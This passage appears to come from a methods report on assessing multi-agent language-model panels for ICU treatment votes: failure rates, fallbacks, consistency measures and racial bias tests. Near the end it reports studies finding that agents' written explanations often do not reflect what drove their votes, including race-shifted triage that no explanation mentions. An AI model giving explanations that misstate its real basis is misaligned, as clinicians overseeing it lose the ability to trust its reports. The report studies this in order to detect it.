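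Ties and narrow pluralities usually reflect disagreement about the patient. Such disagreement isn't necessarily a defect, because critical care decisions often have no clear right answer. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use information from AI, makes the same point.

A panel can fail to reach a valid majority for several reasons at once, so the assessor needs a rule for classifying each case. *ClinLens* (2026), a test of agents that analyze clinical data, applies a fixed sequence of checks to each task and classifies it by the first check it fails. In 840 of 1,010 task records, the first failure was in identifying the right episode of care. Under this rule, an early failure can hide later ones, so an unreadable ballot can hide a deep split in a panel's vote.

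Adding all the invalid ballots to the leading option's count shows whether they could have prevented a majority. If the total reaches a majority, the panel might have reached one had those ballots been valid. With two ballots for A, two for B and one unreadable, the total is three of five, so the unreadable ballot may have been decisive. In a panel of seven with three options, two ballots for each and one unreadable, the total is three, one short of a majority, so disagreement alone was enough to prevent one. When a panel stops at a round or time limit, the log should also contain the ballots at that moment, because the limit doesn't explain why the agents were split.

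### How often independent agents fail to agree

Suppose each of three agents independently chooses A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and every ballot is valid. The panel has no majority only if each agent chooses a different option. This can happen in six ways, each with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, so the vote fails in 18% of cases.

Five agents have no majority only if their ballots split two, two and one. Any particular split of this kind can occur in 30 ways, depending on which agents cast which ballots. The chance of failure is the sum of three terms:

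- two for A, two for B, one for C: 30 × 0.5² × 0.3² × 0.2 = 13.5%
- two for A, one for B, two for C: 30 × 0.5² × 0.3 × 0.2² = 9.0%
- one for A, two for B, two for C: 30 × 0.5 × 0.3² × 0.2² = 5.4%

In total, the panel reaches no valid majority in 27.9% of cases. The chances of each possible majority explain why adding two agents makes this failure more likely.

| Agents | Majority for A | Majority for B | Majority for C | No majority |
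|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0% | 21.6% | 10.4% | 18.0% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.3% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| 7 | 50.0% | 12.6% | 3.3% | 34.1% |
| 9 | 50.0% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 38.2% |

Each ballot has an even chance of being for A, so A wins a majority half the time for any odd number of agents. B and C each expect less than half the votes, so a majority for either becomes less likely as the panel grows. The share of cases with no majority rises by the same amount. If A is the best treatment, a larger panel therefore makes fewer wrong recommendations and more often makes none, which is arguably an improvement.

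In very large panels, the failure rate in this example approaches 50%. If no option had a probability of at least 0.5, the rate would approach 100%. If one option has a probability well above 0.5, adding agents eventually helps. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the vote fails in 8.4% of cases with three agents, 9.7% with five and 7.8% with nine. Even-sized panels do much worse. Four agents need three matching votes, and with the original probabilities they fall short in 57.7% of cases.

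#### Adding invalid ballots

With only two options, an odd number of valid ballots always produces a majority. Invalid ballots change that. Suppose agents favor one option with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, but 5% of ballots are invalid. Each agent then casts a valid ballot for the first option with probability 0.665 and for the second with 0.285. Three agents fail to give two matching valid ballots if:

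- one ballot is invalid and the other two disagree: 6 × 0.665 × 0.285 × 0.05 = 5.69%
- two ballots are invalid: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.71%
- all three are invalid: 0.05³ = 0.01%

In total, the panel reaches no valid majority in 6.4% of cases, which is higher than the rate of invalid ballots. Using five agents doesn't fix this, since they fail in 6.9% of cases.

The result also depends on what counts as a majority. If the software drops invalid ballots and takes a majority of the rest, a single valid ballot out of three is enough for a recommendation. The reported failure rate falls to 5.7%, but in 0.7% of cases one agent has decided alone. A better fix is to give every agent with an invalid ballot one more try. If the second try is also invalid 5% of the time, the failure rate drops from 6.4% to about 0.3%. A retry won't help if the patient's record is too long for the model, because the second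 answer will probably be cut off too.

#### Agents that aren't independent

Agents running on the same model and reading the same summary tend to make the same choice, so they will usually fail to reach a valid majority less often than these figures suggest. This improves the panel only if the votes that no longer fail are mostly right. Suppose three agents with the original probabilities vote independently in half the cases and all copy one shared choice in the other half. Vote failures fall from 18% to 9%. If A is the right answer, the panel is still right half the time, but its wrong recommendations rise from 32% of cases to 41%.

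### Published failure rates

Searches of PubMed, preprints, news and the web up to December 2026 found no ICU treatment study that reports how often a panel fails to reach a valid majority. The closest medical figures come from a panel that predicts complications after surgery, and the most detailed figures come from tests on general knowledge and reasoning questions.

#### The aortic-dissection panel

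*A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* concerns patients who had emergency surgery for a tear in the wall of the aorta. Three agents play a cardiovascular surgeon, an anesthesiologist and a neurologist. Each estimates the probability that the patient will have a stroke, brain hemorrhage, paralysis of the legs or coma. The discussion ends when the highest and lowest estimates are no more than 0.1 apart, or after 17 rounds. A supervisor agent then reports the average estimate as the panel's answer.

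The panel reached no valid majority in 2 of 230 cases (0.9%) when its agents ran on GPT-5 and had summary statistics from earlier patients. It reached a valid majority in every case when the GPT-5 agents did not have those statistics, and when the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, with or without them. In a later group of 120 patients, the panel failed to reach a valid majority in only one case, with DeepSeek-V3.

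These rates don't apply to a treatment vote. A gap of 0.1 is a lenient standard for copies of one model. When the researchers repeated GPT-5's predictions five times for each of 50 patients, the highest and lowest differed by only 0.036 to 0.054 on average, depending on the setup. Estimates that count as agreeing can also point to different actions. The researchers considered warning thresholds between 0.10 and 0.30 clinically relevant, and estimates of 0.16 and 0.25 would fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.20. Treatment options A, B and C can't be averaged. The supervisor also gives an answer even after a failed discussion, so the accuracy figures don't show the two failures unless they are counted separately.

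#### Comparing decision rules

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared decision rules while keeping the rest of the panel the same. Three agents running on Llama 3, a model family from 2024, discussed general knowledge and reasoning questions. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted on one another's solutions. If the vote was tied, they talked for another round and voted again. If they were still undecided after five rounds, the first agent's solution became the answer.

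The following figures are for the smaller Llama 3 model on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The last column shows discussions that reached the fifth round, so it is an upper limit on failures.

| Voting rule | Decided at the first vote | Reached the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: one vote per agent | 99.33% | 0.17% |
| Cumulative: up to 25 points to distribute | 94.00% | 0.50% |
| Ranked: solutions in order of preference | 91.17% | 1.00% |
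| Approval: any number of votes | 26.67% | 59.00% |

Approval voting failed because the agents often approved every solution, which produced a tie. Kaesberg and colleagues confirm that the 59% ended without an agreed solution. The fallback gave each of those questions an answer, but approval voting scored only 43.0% on MMLU, compared with 53.3% for simple voting. The gap was wider with the larger Llama model, which scored 50.2% with approval voting, 75.5% with simple voting and 72.7% answering alone. Several ICU treatments are often acceptable, so a panel that lets agents endorse all of them also needs a way to choose among them, such as a ranking.

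Simple voting almost never failed to produce a majority, although three agents choosing at random among three solutions would all differ in 22% of cases. This is probably because the agents had already talked for three rounds before voting. Kaesberg and colleagues observed that agents often improved the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own. Failure rates measured after discussion should therefore be reported with the rate from the initial vote, if there was one.

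The study also tested consensus rules, under which each agent indicates whether it agrees with the previous message. Under a unanimity rule, 2.67% of discussions went to the fifth round, compared with 0.50% under both a majority rule and a "supermajority" rule of more than 66%. With three agents, the last two rules are the same, because two of three is 66.7%. Stating a rule as a number of agents is clearer than stating it as a percentage.

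Format errors can make one decision rule look much better than another. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, the smaller model averaged 54.8% with voting (excluding approval voting) and 28.4% with consensus. The larger model averaged 59.6% and 60.9%, respectively. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the smaller model failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules, which probably accounts for most of voting's apparent advantage. Counting invalid answers separately would have made this clear immediately.

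Some study designs prevent failures that would otherwise be counted. *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure* tested GPT-5 on 100 gastrointestinal cancer cases, using five kinds of prompt and a majority vote. All the prompts forbade the model to refer the case for further discussion by a hospital team, so that each answer could be compared with the real team's decision. This restriction is reasonable for comparing treatment choices, but it means the study can't show how often the model would have declined to choose.

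### What to do when the vote fails

A failed vote needs a fallback, and the designers should fix it before testing.

#### Another round of discussion

Another round often breaks a tie. In the MMLU test, ranked voting left 8.83% of questions undecided at the first vote, and the fourth round settled 7.83 of those 8.83 percentage points. But agents can reach agreement without gaining any new information. In a separate test by Kaesberg and colleagues, accuracy on reasoning questions tended to fall slightly as the number of rounds before the vote rose from one to ten, although it jumped at the tenth.

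The main drawback is the added time. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a preprint on predicting deaths in two sets of ICU records. Letting specialist agents revise their risk scores took 1.97 and 1.52 times as long as fixed voting, with no clear gain in accuracy. This evidence is second-hand and concerns prediction rather than treatment decisions, but additional model calls would be expected to take longer.

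Further discussion is especially unhelpful when the agents disagree because a fact is missing, such as the result of the leg-raise test in the septic-shock case. The panel should then be able to answer "do this test first".

#### Plurality

Choosing the option with the most votes takes no time, but it doesn't show how few models may have supported it. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* defines the "majority" answer of 34 models as the most frequent one, so with four options, an answer could win with only ten votes. The study separately reports the share of models that chose the winning answer, and an ICU display should do the same.

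Plurality also can't settle any of the failures calculated above (18% and 27.9% of votes). With three options and either three or five valid ballots, every vote without a majority is a tie for first place (one each, or two, two and one). Plurality helps when there are more agents, more options or invalid ballots. Among seven agents, for example, 34.1% of votes have no majority. Plurality settles those that split three, two and two (18.9% of all votes) but not those that split three, three and one (15.2%).

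#### A designated tie-breaker

Having one agent break ties always produces an answer, and does so quickly if that agent has already voted. *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models* combined three models to answer 25 questions on managing aortic dissection. If all three disagreed, GPT-4V would decide, because it had done best in a pilot study. The models were unanimous on 21 questions and split two to one on the other four, so the rule was never needed. This is only weak evidence that the rule would rarely be needed, because a panel that reaches no majority in one case in ten would still reach one on all 25 questions about 7% of the time.

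Choosing the tie-breaker by past performance is sensible when the models differ, but if the agents are interchangeable copies of one model, it amounts to picking an agent at random. In a three-way split, each agent is equally likely to be the one that chose A. A tie-breaker named in advance therefore chooses A a third of the time, although each agent chooses A half the time overall. When a five-agent panel reaches no valid majority, the figure is about 36%. The same applies to using the first agent's answer, as Kaesberg and colleagues did, if the agents voted independently. The doctor's screen should therefore show when a tie-breaker chose the recommendation.

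#### Abstention and arbitration

CAMP is the diagnostic system from *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, whose agents may abstain. An agent acting as the attending physician first accepts or rejects each candidate diagnosis. It then recruits three specialists, who vote keep, refuse or neutral on every diagnosis and quote evidence from the patient's notes. A router, the part of the program that decides what happens next, applies three rules:

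- If the specialists who take a side all agree and outnumber the neutral ones, the router applies their verdict.
- If those who take a side agree but don't outnumber the neutral ones, or if everyone is neutral, the attending agent's first judgment stands.
- If at least one specialist votes keep and another votes refuse, the attending agent reads their evidence and makes the final decision.

A diagnosis with two votes to keep it and one to refuse it goes to arbitration, although a majority rule would accept it. In one case, two specialists refused a diagnosis of mastitis (inflammation of the breast) because the patient had no general signs of inflammation and scans showed no abscess or mass. An infectious-disease agent voted to keep it because of redness and swelling. The attending agent correctly sided with the minority, reasoning that the missing signs would appear only in more advanced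 disease.

In tests on 2,000 hospital cases from MIMIC-IV, CAMP scored higher than majority voting with all three models used in the comparison. The F1 scores were 87.5 versus 85.8 with Llama-3.1-70B, 85.1 versus 78.2 with Gemma-3-27B, and 82.2 versus 74.0 with GPT-OSS-20B. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from arbitration, because CAMP also recruits its specialists differently and lets them abstain. With Llama, CAMP got every diagnosis right in 67.1% of cases, barely more than the 66.6% for majority voting, and processed about two and a half times as much text.

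CAMP would need an additional rule for combining or choosing treatments before it could be used for treatment decisions. It judges each diagnosis separately because a patient can have several. If it judged treatments that way, it might accept both vasopressin and fluid for the woman in septic shock, or reject all three options. Its researchers also warn that several model calls per case may be impractical when time is short.

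An arbiter can be wrong too, and its explanation may make a weak decision look well founded. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) includes a check for cases in which the final decision-maker rejects a minority's correct view in favor of the majority's wrong one. Assessors should score arbitrated cases separately to see whether the arbiter does better than a simple vote would have.

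#### Deferral

When the panel defers, it passes the case to the doctor without a recommendation. This leaves the failure visible, but it lowers coverage, and the panel may already have used up valuable time. If every case were like the five-agent example, the panel would defer 27.9% of them. A short time limit limits the delay, provided that the screen clearly shows that the panel reached no decision, because a doctor who sees a blank field may keep waiting for an answer.

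For urgent decisions such as the septic-shock case, the safest default seems to be to hold a single vote and leave the decision to the doctor if there is no valid majority. The doctor has to be ready to act without the panel anyway, and a forced answer is least trustworthy when the agents disagree. Arbitration is easier to justify for decisions that can wait, such as whether to change an antibiotic tomorrow. No ICU trial has compared these fallbacks, so this argument is based on time and arithmetic rather than patient outcomes.

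### Keeping failures in the denominator

Suppose a panel receives 100 cases. The vote fails in 12, and the panel gives 80 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Two accuracy figures are possible:

- among answered cases: 80 / (80 + 8) = 90.9%
- among all cases: 80 / 100 = 80%

The higher figure, 90.9%, estimates how often the panel's recommendation is correct when it makes one. The lower figure is the share of all cases in which the doctor gets a correct recommendation. Reporting only the higher figure leaves out the 12 cases in which the panel reached no valid majority, and these probably include many of the hardest patients.

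The two accuracy figures can rank systems differently. Suppose a tie-breaker decides the 12 failed cases and gets four right, about what the lottery above would produce. Accuracy among all cases rises from 80% to 84%, but accuracy among answered cases falls from 90.9% to 84%. The number of wrong recommendations doubles, from 8 to 16. Whether the tie-breaker is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong recommendation does compared with no recommendation. The assessor should report the number of right, wrong and unanswered cases for each system. In this example, the panel has 80 right, 8 wrong and 12 unanswered without the tie-breaker, and 84 right, 16 wrong and 0 unanswered with it.

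Some studies handle cases without a majority well. In *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, Abdullahi, Singh and Eickhoff (2024) gave chatbots from 2023 three differently worded prompts per case and took a majority vote. If all three answers differed, they scored the case as a failure and kept it in the total. *PrecLLM*, a system that extracts information from patient records, combines yes-or-no findings from a patient's notes and labels the result "Undecided" if the yes and no findings tie or every finding is "Unknown". A separate label is more useful for a treatment panel because it distinguishes cases where the panel gave no advice from cases where it gave bad advice.

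Comparisons between systems can lose cases in a similar way. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) compares an ICU assistant called ICUGuardian with single-agent systems on questions that both answered. On 512 such questions, ICUGuardian scored 4.46 and a baseline using the Qwen model scored 3.90. This compares answer quality fairly, but it leaves out every question that only one system answered. A study of a panel should therefore report results for all cases as well as for shared cases.

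With 12 failures in 100 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%, even if the test cases are typical of the patients the hospital would use the panel for.

### What a study should report

- The number of agents and options, and the number of matching ballots needed for a decision.
- How the software treats invalid ballots, and how many retries it allows.
- The share of invalid ballots for each agent and model, with missing or unreadable answers separate from options outside the list.
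- The number of vote failures by cause, at both the initial and the final vote, with the ballots for each failed case.
- The round and time limits, and how many cases reached them.
- The fallback, how many cases it decided and how many of those it got right.
- The number of right, wrong and unanswered cases out of all cases submitted, with accuracy among answered cases as an additional figure.
- The time until the doctor received a recommendation or a notice of failure, including the slowest cases.
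- Whether patients in the failed cases were sicker than the rest, or had more missing data.

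## Measuring disagreement between agents and between repeated runs

A count of vote failures includes disagreement only when it prevents a majority. For example, the five agents might vote three to two for vasopressin (A) in the septic-shock case, then three to two for raising norepinephrine (B) when given the same record a minute later. Neither vote counts as a failure, but the doctor would get different advice depending on when they ran the system.

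Assessors should test four kinds of inconsistency separately, because a panel can do well on one and badly on another.

| Inconsistency | What stays the same | What the assessor changes | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between agents in one run | The case and the run | The agent or its role | Initial ballots |
| Between identical runs | Every input and setting | Nothing | Final recommendations and each agent's ballots |
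| Between equivalent wordings | The medical facts | The wording | Recommendations for each wording |
| Between reasoning and ballot | The rest of the case | A fact the agent gave as its reason | The ballot before and after |

### Three measures

Suppose the assessor has five ballots for each of four cases. The arithmetic is the same whether the ballots come from five agents or from five runs of one agent.

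| Case | A | B | C | Flip rate | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 40% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | | 30% | 0.56 |

The flip rate is the share of ballot pairs that differ. Five ballots form ten pairs. In case 2, the one ballot for B differs from each of the four ballots for A, so the flip rate is 4/10.

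Entropy measures how widely the ballots spread over the options. If p is an option's share of the ballots, then

entropy = −sum of (p × log₂ p)

over all options with at least one ballot. With three options it runs from 0, when all ballots match, to 1.58, when each option gets a third. Entropy is more sensitive than the flip rate to ballots scattering over extra options. Going from a three-two split to a three-one-one split raises the flip rate from 60% to 70%, but entropy from 0.97 to 1.37.

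Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is 0.70 here, which is 1 minus the average flip rate. Of the 20 ballots, 11 are for A, 8 for B and 1 for C, so two ballots drawn at random from the whole pool would match with probability 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05² = 0.465. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.465) / (1 − 0.465) = 0.44.

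#### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Now take four other cases, most of which call for A. In two, all five ballots are for A, and in the other two, four are for A and one is for B. Observed agreement rises to 0.80, but 90% of all ballots are for A, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. Agreement is high because nearly all the ballots are for A, and knowing which case a ballot came from hardly helps to predict it. If every ballot were for A, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

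A model can also agree with doctors often just because one treatment is more common. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice Guideline–Concordant Treatment* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 80 patients with a severely narrowed heart valve. The hospital's heart team had chosen catheter-based valve replacement for 56 of them and open surgery for 24. A program that always answered "catheter" would agree with the team 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The researchers attribute some models' fairly high accuracy on unprocessed records largely to this imbalance.

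When there are many possible treatments, chance agreement is close to zero and kappa is almost the same as raw agreement. Assessors should report the flip rate and each option's share of the ballots alongside kappa, so readers can tell whether this is the case.

### Disagreement between agents

The assessor should compare agents by their initial ballots, because later agreement may come from the discussion alone. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites evidence that groups of language-model agents converge more strongly in simulated debates than groups of people do, and that agents playing a role drift toward the model's default positions.

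A useful control is to run the same model five times with no roles. If a cardiologist agent and a nephrologist agent disagree no more often than two runs of the plain model, their roles probably add little variety beyond chance. Evaluators can then calculate kappa for each set of ballots. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses Fleiss' kappa to compare three runs of one model and Cohen's kappa, a version for two raters, to compare different models.

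### Disagreement between identical runs

To test repeatability, the assessor submits the same record several times in fresh sessions and compares the recommended treatments, because runs with the same score can still contain different orders. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models five times on each of 50 tasks, such as ordering a test or a drug, in a simulated hospital record system. In one setup, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 of them, a code, recorded value or dose changed. Yet in 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed the benchmark. These rates are weak evidence about stronger models, but the same comparison works for any model. For a treatment panel, it should include the dose as well as the chosen option.

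Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of run pairs that differ rather than the share of cases with any difference, which rises with the number of runs. If an agent chooses A 90% of the time and B otherwise, two runs differ 18% of the time however many runs the assessor makes. But the chance of seeing at least one difference is 41% with five runs and 65% with ten. Five runs can also miss rare differences, since an agent that departs from its usual answer in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of giving the usual answer all five times.

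Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero doesn't guarantee repeatability. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 4 of 12 test setups at temperature zero returned more than one text in 20 tries when other requests were running on the same server. Repeatability also varies between models. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), GPT-4.1's answers at temperature zero were more alike from run to run than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The assessor should therefore test repeatability on the hospital's own installation under its usual load.

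Newer models still vary between runs, and their average score can stay steady even when their answers change. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on clinical questions. In one setup, the overall scores for the first three runs were 59.3, 59.3 and 59.6. But the model gave the same set of answers in all five runs on between 29.7% and 74.9% of questions, depending on the setup.

#### Four hospital decisions

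In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) tested six models on four short cases involving decisions on which hospital doctors are known to disagree. They ran each case in five fresh sessions per model and took the model's most frequent answer as its recommendation.

| Decision | Models in favor | Models against |
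|---|---|---|
| Transfuse a patient with borderline-low hemoglobin | 4 | 2 |
| Restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer | 3 | 3 |
| Discharge a patient whose kidney test has slightly worsened | 3 | 3 |
| Give a temporary blood thinner around a procedure | 1 | 5 |

Each model answered each case five times, giving 24 model-case pairs with five answers each. In 12 pairs the model gave the same answer every time, in 6 it split four to one, and in 6 it split three to two. The study gives a three-to-two split an "internal consistency" of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, although that is the lowest score possible with two options and five runs.

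The study's tables contain enough detail to calculate how often two sessions disagreed. Two sessions with the same model disagreed 25% of the time on average, and two sessions with different models disagreed 47% of the time. On these cases, a panel of copies of one model would have shown only about half the disagreement of a mixed panel. The gap between the two rates matters more than the exact figures, because the study used four cases and models from early 2025.

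#### Heart-valve decisions

Roeschl and colleagues asked nine mostly older models ten times about each of 80 patients, at temperature zero. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 consistently gave the same recommendation for a given patient, while smaller models' recommendations tended to conflict between runs. For a 72-year-old woman with no other relevant illnesses, GPT-3.5 recommended surgery in one run and the catheter procedure in another.

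The researchers measured reliability with entropy and with the intraclass correlation, which is high when answers vary between patients but not between repeated runs on the same patient. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0 to 1 across models. Models were generally more reliable, and gave fewer indeterminate answers, when given short physician-written case summaries and an extract from the guideline. The highest kappa for agreement with the heart team rose from 0.22 with the original reports to 0.63 with the summaries and extract. A panel tested on such summaries may therefore seem much more consistent than it will be on real hospital records. A simple flowchart program given the same curated information did about as well as the best models.

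Indeterminate answers should count as a separate category. If an agent chooses A twice and gives no usable answer three times, its flip rate is 60%. Dropping the three unusable answers would reduce the rate to zero.

#### Cancer treatment

*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* assessed answers for 30 cases against three sets of guidelines, taking the majority of three GPT-5.4 runs. All three runs agreed in 61 of the 90 combinations of case and guideline (68%).

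Majority voting did not bring the advice closer to the German guidelines. The majority answer followed them fully in 21 of 30 cases (70%), compared with 67 of 90 individual runs (74%). The difference is too small to show that voting did harm. The researchers warn that a two-to-one vote can hide a reasonable minority option, which a real tumour board would have discussed.

#### How much voting steadies a panel

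Voting reduces run-to-run variation most when the agents already lean clearly one way. Suppose five independent agents each choose A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise. Two runs of a single agent differ 42% of the time, but two runs of the five-agent vote differ 27% of the time. If the probability of A is 0.55, the figures are 49.5% and 48%, so voting barely helps when the agents are closely divided. Voting will help less than this calculation suggests if the agents are copies of one model that make the same errors.

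### Consistent and wrong

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In *Comparative evaluation and performance of large language models on expert level critical care questions*, Workum, Volkers and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions at the level of the European intensive-care exam. They asked each model 100 of the questions ten times and called it consistent on a question if at least eight answers matched. Mistral Large was consistent on all 100 questions but wrong on 19 of them. GPT-4o was consistent on 96 and wrong on 11 of those.

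Five copies of Mistral Large would probably have all, or nearly all, given those same 19 wrong answers. The models had extensive exam knowledge, but that doesn't prevent repeated errors. On a practice exam, GPT-4o scored 89.0%, while the 350 physicians who had taken it averaged 61.9%.

The eight-out-of-ten threshold is also lenient. If eight runs answer A and two answer B, two of those runs chosen at random differ 36% of the time.

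Agreement between repeated runs can also make faulty reasoning seem reliable. In the kidney case used by Landon and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against discharge in all five sessions, but it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

### Disagreement between equivalent wordings

Doctors describe the same patient in different words, and a panel's advice shouldn't depend on whether a note has "MAP 58" or "mean arterial pressure 58 mm Hg". It is hard to make sure that a rewording keeps the medical meaning, because software that compares texts by word use rates "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as similar even though they mean opposite things.

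Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, developed a careful procedure:

1. A language model rewrites each question in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, replacing medical terms with everyday ones or changing the order of a sentence. It must not change numbers, doses, timing or negations.
2. Three models trained to judge logical implication check whether the original implies the new version and the new version implies the original. At least two must accept it in both directions.
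3. Two language models and a clinician review the accepted versions. The clinician then re-examines any that the language models rejected.

The flip rate for a question is the share of its approved rewordings that change the model's answer. Of 2,000 rewordings, 1,761 were approved. Researchers tested 16 small open models and found that medical training did not consistently make a model less sensitive to wording. The questions were exam-style, so for ICU records a clinician should also check drug names, units and measurement times.

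Some of these flips would have happened without any rewording. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also distinguishes the effect of a changed prompt from a model's normal variability. The assessor should run each wording several times and compare how often each option is chosen, because the flip rate alone can miss a real shift. Suppose an agent chooses A over B in 90% of runs with one wording and 70% with another. Two runs with the same wording differ 30% of the time, averaged across the two wordings, and two runs with different wordings differ 34% of the time. A shift of 20 percentage points in the advice therefore adds only four points to the flip rate.

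#### Comparing models with doctors

Physicians can help show whether a rewording should have changed a model's answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender or the tone of the text in cases about whether someone needed self-care, a visit or a test. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians on the original cases (91.7% versus 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when the patient's description was more emotional or colloquial.

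The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the change. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the five models' accuracy fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points. Selecting cases this way favors the physicians, but the result is still good evidence that the models reacted to details that did not change the physicians' majority answer.

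### Changing one demographic word

Changing only a patient's stated race is a stricter version of the rewording test. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) used 120 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. The same patient might be "a 47-year-old White male" in one version and "a 47-year-old Black male" in another. Panels of five agents assigned each case a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The agents answered alone, discussed the case for two rounds, and passed their decisions to a final model call that chose the panel's answer.

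The researchers tested five open models with four discussion structures, running each of the 20 combinations three times. Depending on the structure, agents could read all the others' answers, those of two neighbors, only the previous agent's, or messages routed through a central agent. In 57 of the 60 runs, the panel gave the Black versions more urgent triage on average, and in the other three there was no difference.

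The average gap was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a triage level, depending on the model and structure. A gap of 0.05 means a net shift of five levels per 100 patients. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence than their size. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would have changed even if the patient's race had not, but random changes should go both ways about equally. When Llama's agents answered alone, 99 changes made triage more urgent for the Black version and 11 made it more urgent for the White version. The 60 runs reused the same 120 cases, so their results aren't independent.

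Agreement within a panel can't show whether its answer would change with the patient's race. In one case, a 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a procedure. For the White version, all five agents chose level 3 throughout. For the Black version, three agents initially chose level 2 and two chose level 3. After one round of discussion, those two switched to level 2, so both panels ended up unanimous but one level apart.

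Checking accuracy by race wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the panels' average errors for the two versions were almost equal on the 60 cases with a recorded triage level.

Telling the final model call to ignore race, or removing race from the case text it received, made little difference because the agents' triage levels already reflected the racial gap. Asking every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of 20 combinations. Wang and colleagues favor giving each agent a different version of the patient and having the agents discuss the case together. They report that this cut the gap by 67% to 94% when every agent could read all the others. But they calculated this reduction by comparing a gap between two agents inside the new panel with a gap between the final decisions of two ordinary panels. Removing race from every agent's input was simpler, necessarily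 brought the gap to zero, and kept average accuracy about the same, though other details in a full hospital record could still reveal a patient's race.

The study covers emergency triage and moderately sized open models, so the gap may differ in size or direction for ICU treatment. The same test can easily be used there by running the whole panel on each version, comparing the final recommendations, and counting the changes in each direction.

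### Disagreement between reasoning and ballot

An agent's explanation may not give the actual reason for its vote. The simplest check is to look for contradictions, such as an explanation that argues for more fluid followed by a vote for vasopressin. A clinician can guess each vote from the explanation alone, and the assessor can count how many guesses differ from the actual votes.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a harder test: removing something the explanation mentions and checking whether the answer changes. If an agent cites the woman's heart failure as its reason for rejecting fluid, the assessor can delete the heart failure from the record and run the case again several times. If the agent rejects fluid just as often, heart failure may not have influenced its vote. This isn't proof, because another fact, such as the fluid she has already had, could be enough to support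 the same choice.

Tests often find that a model's written explanation has little effect on its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews a study by Afolabi and colleagues in which only about 10% of the steps in models' written reasoning individually affected the answer. Removing a step improved the prediction about as often as it made it worse. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared models on 150 medical exam questions and reports that consistent answers and consensus can both hide reasoning that diverges or that the model made up afterwards.

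Reading the agents' explanations also fails to reveal the effect of race. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with two models and asked every agent for its reasons. In 62 of 720 pairs of runs, the final triage differed between the White and Black versions. None of the 1,983 explanations the agents wrote in those runs mentioned race.

### When disagreement is a defect

In the cancer study, the model departed from the guidelines more often when the tumour board also did (5 of 9 cases) than when the board followed them (4 of 21). The largest group of major departures concerned chemotherapy that the guidelines leave optional, so different answers in those cases may reflect a real choice.

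Low disagreement between models can hide the uncertainty of a decision. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings varied much less than physicians' ratings of the same scenarios. Landon and colleagues found no mention that the decisions were uncertain in the output of any of their six models.

When two treatments are reasonable, a panel would do better to present both and state what would decide between them, such as the woman's response to the leg-raise test. Naming one at random isn't useful advice. If the recommendation changes when only the patient's race changes, that is a defect even if both answers are medically acceptable, because care then depends on something other than the patient's condition.

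For other flips, the assessor can use physicians' grades of each option as preferred, acceptable or harmful. Suppose two panels each have a flip rate of 20%. One alternates between adding vasopressin, which the physicians grade as preferred, and briefly raising norepinephrine, which they grade as acceptable. The other alternates between adding vasopressin and giving a large dose of fluid, which they grade as harmful. The assessor should report flips into harmful options separately, because only the second panel's flips would put the patient in danger.

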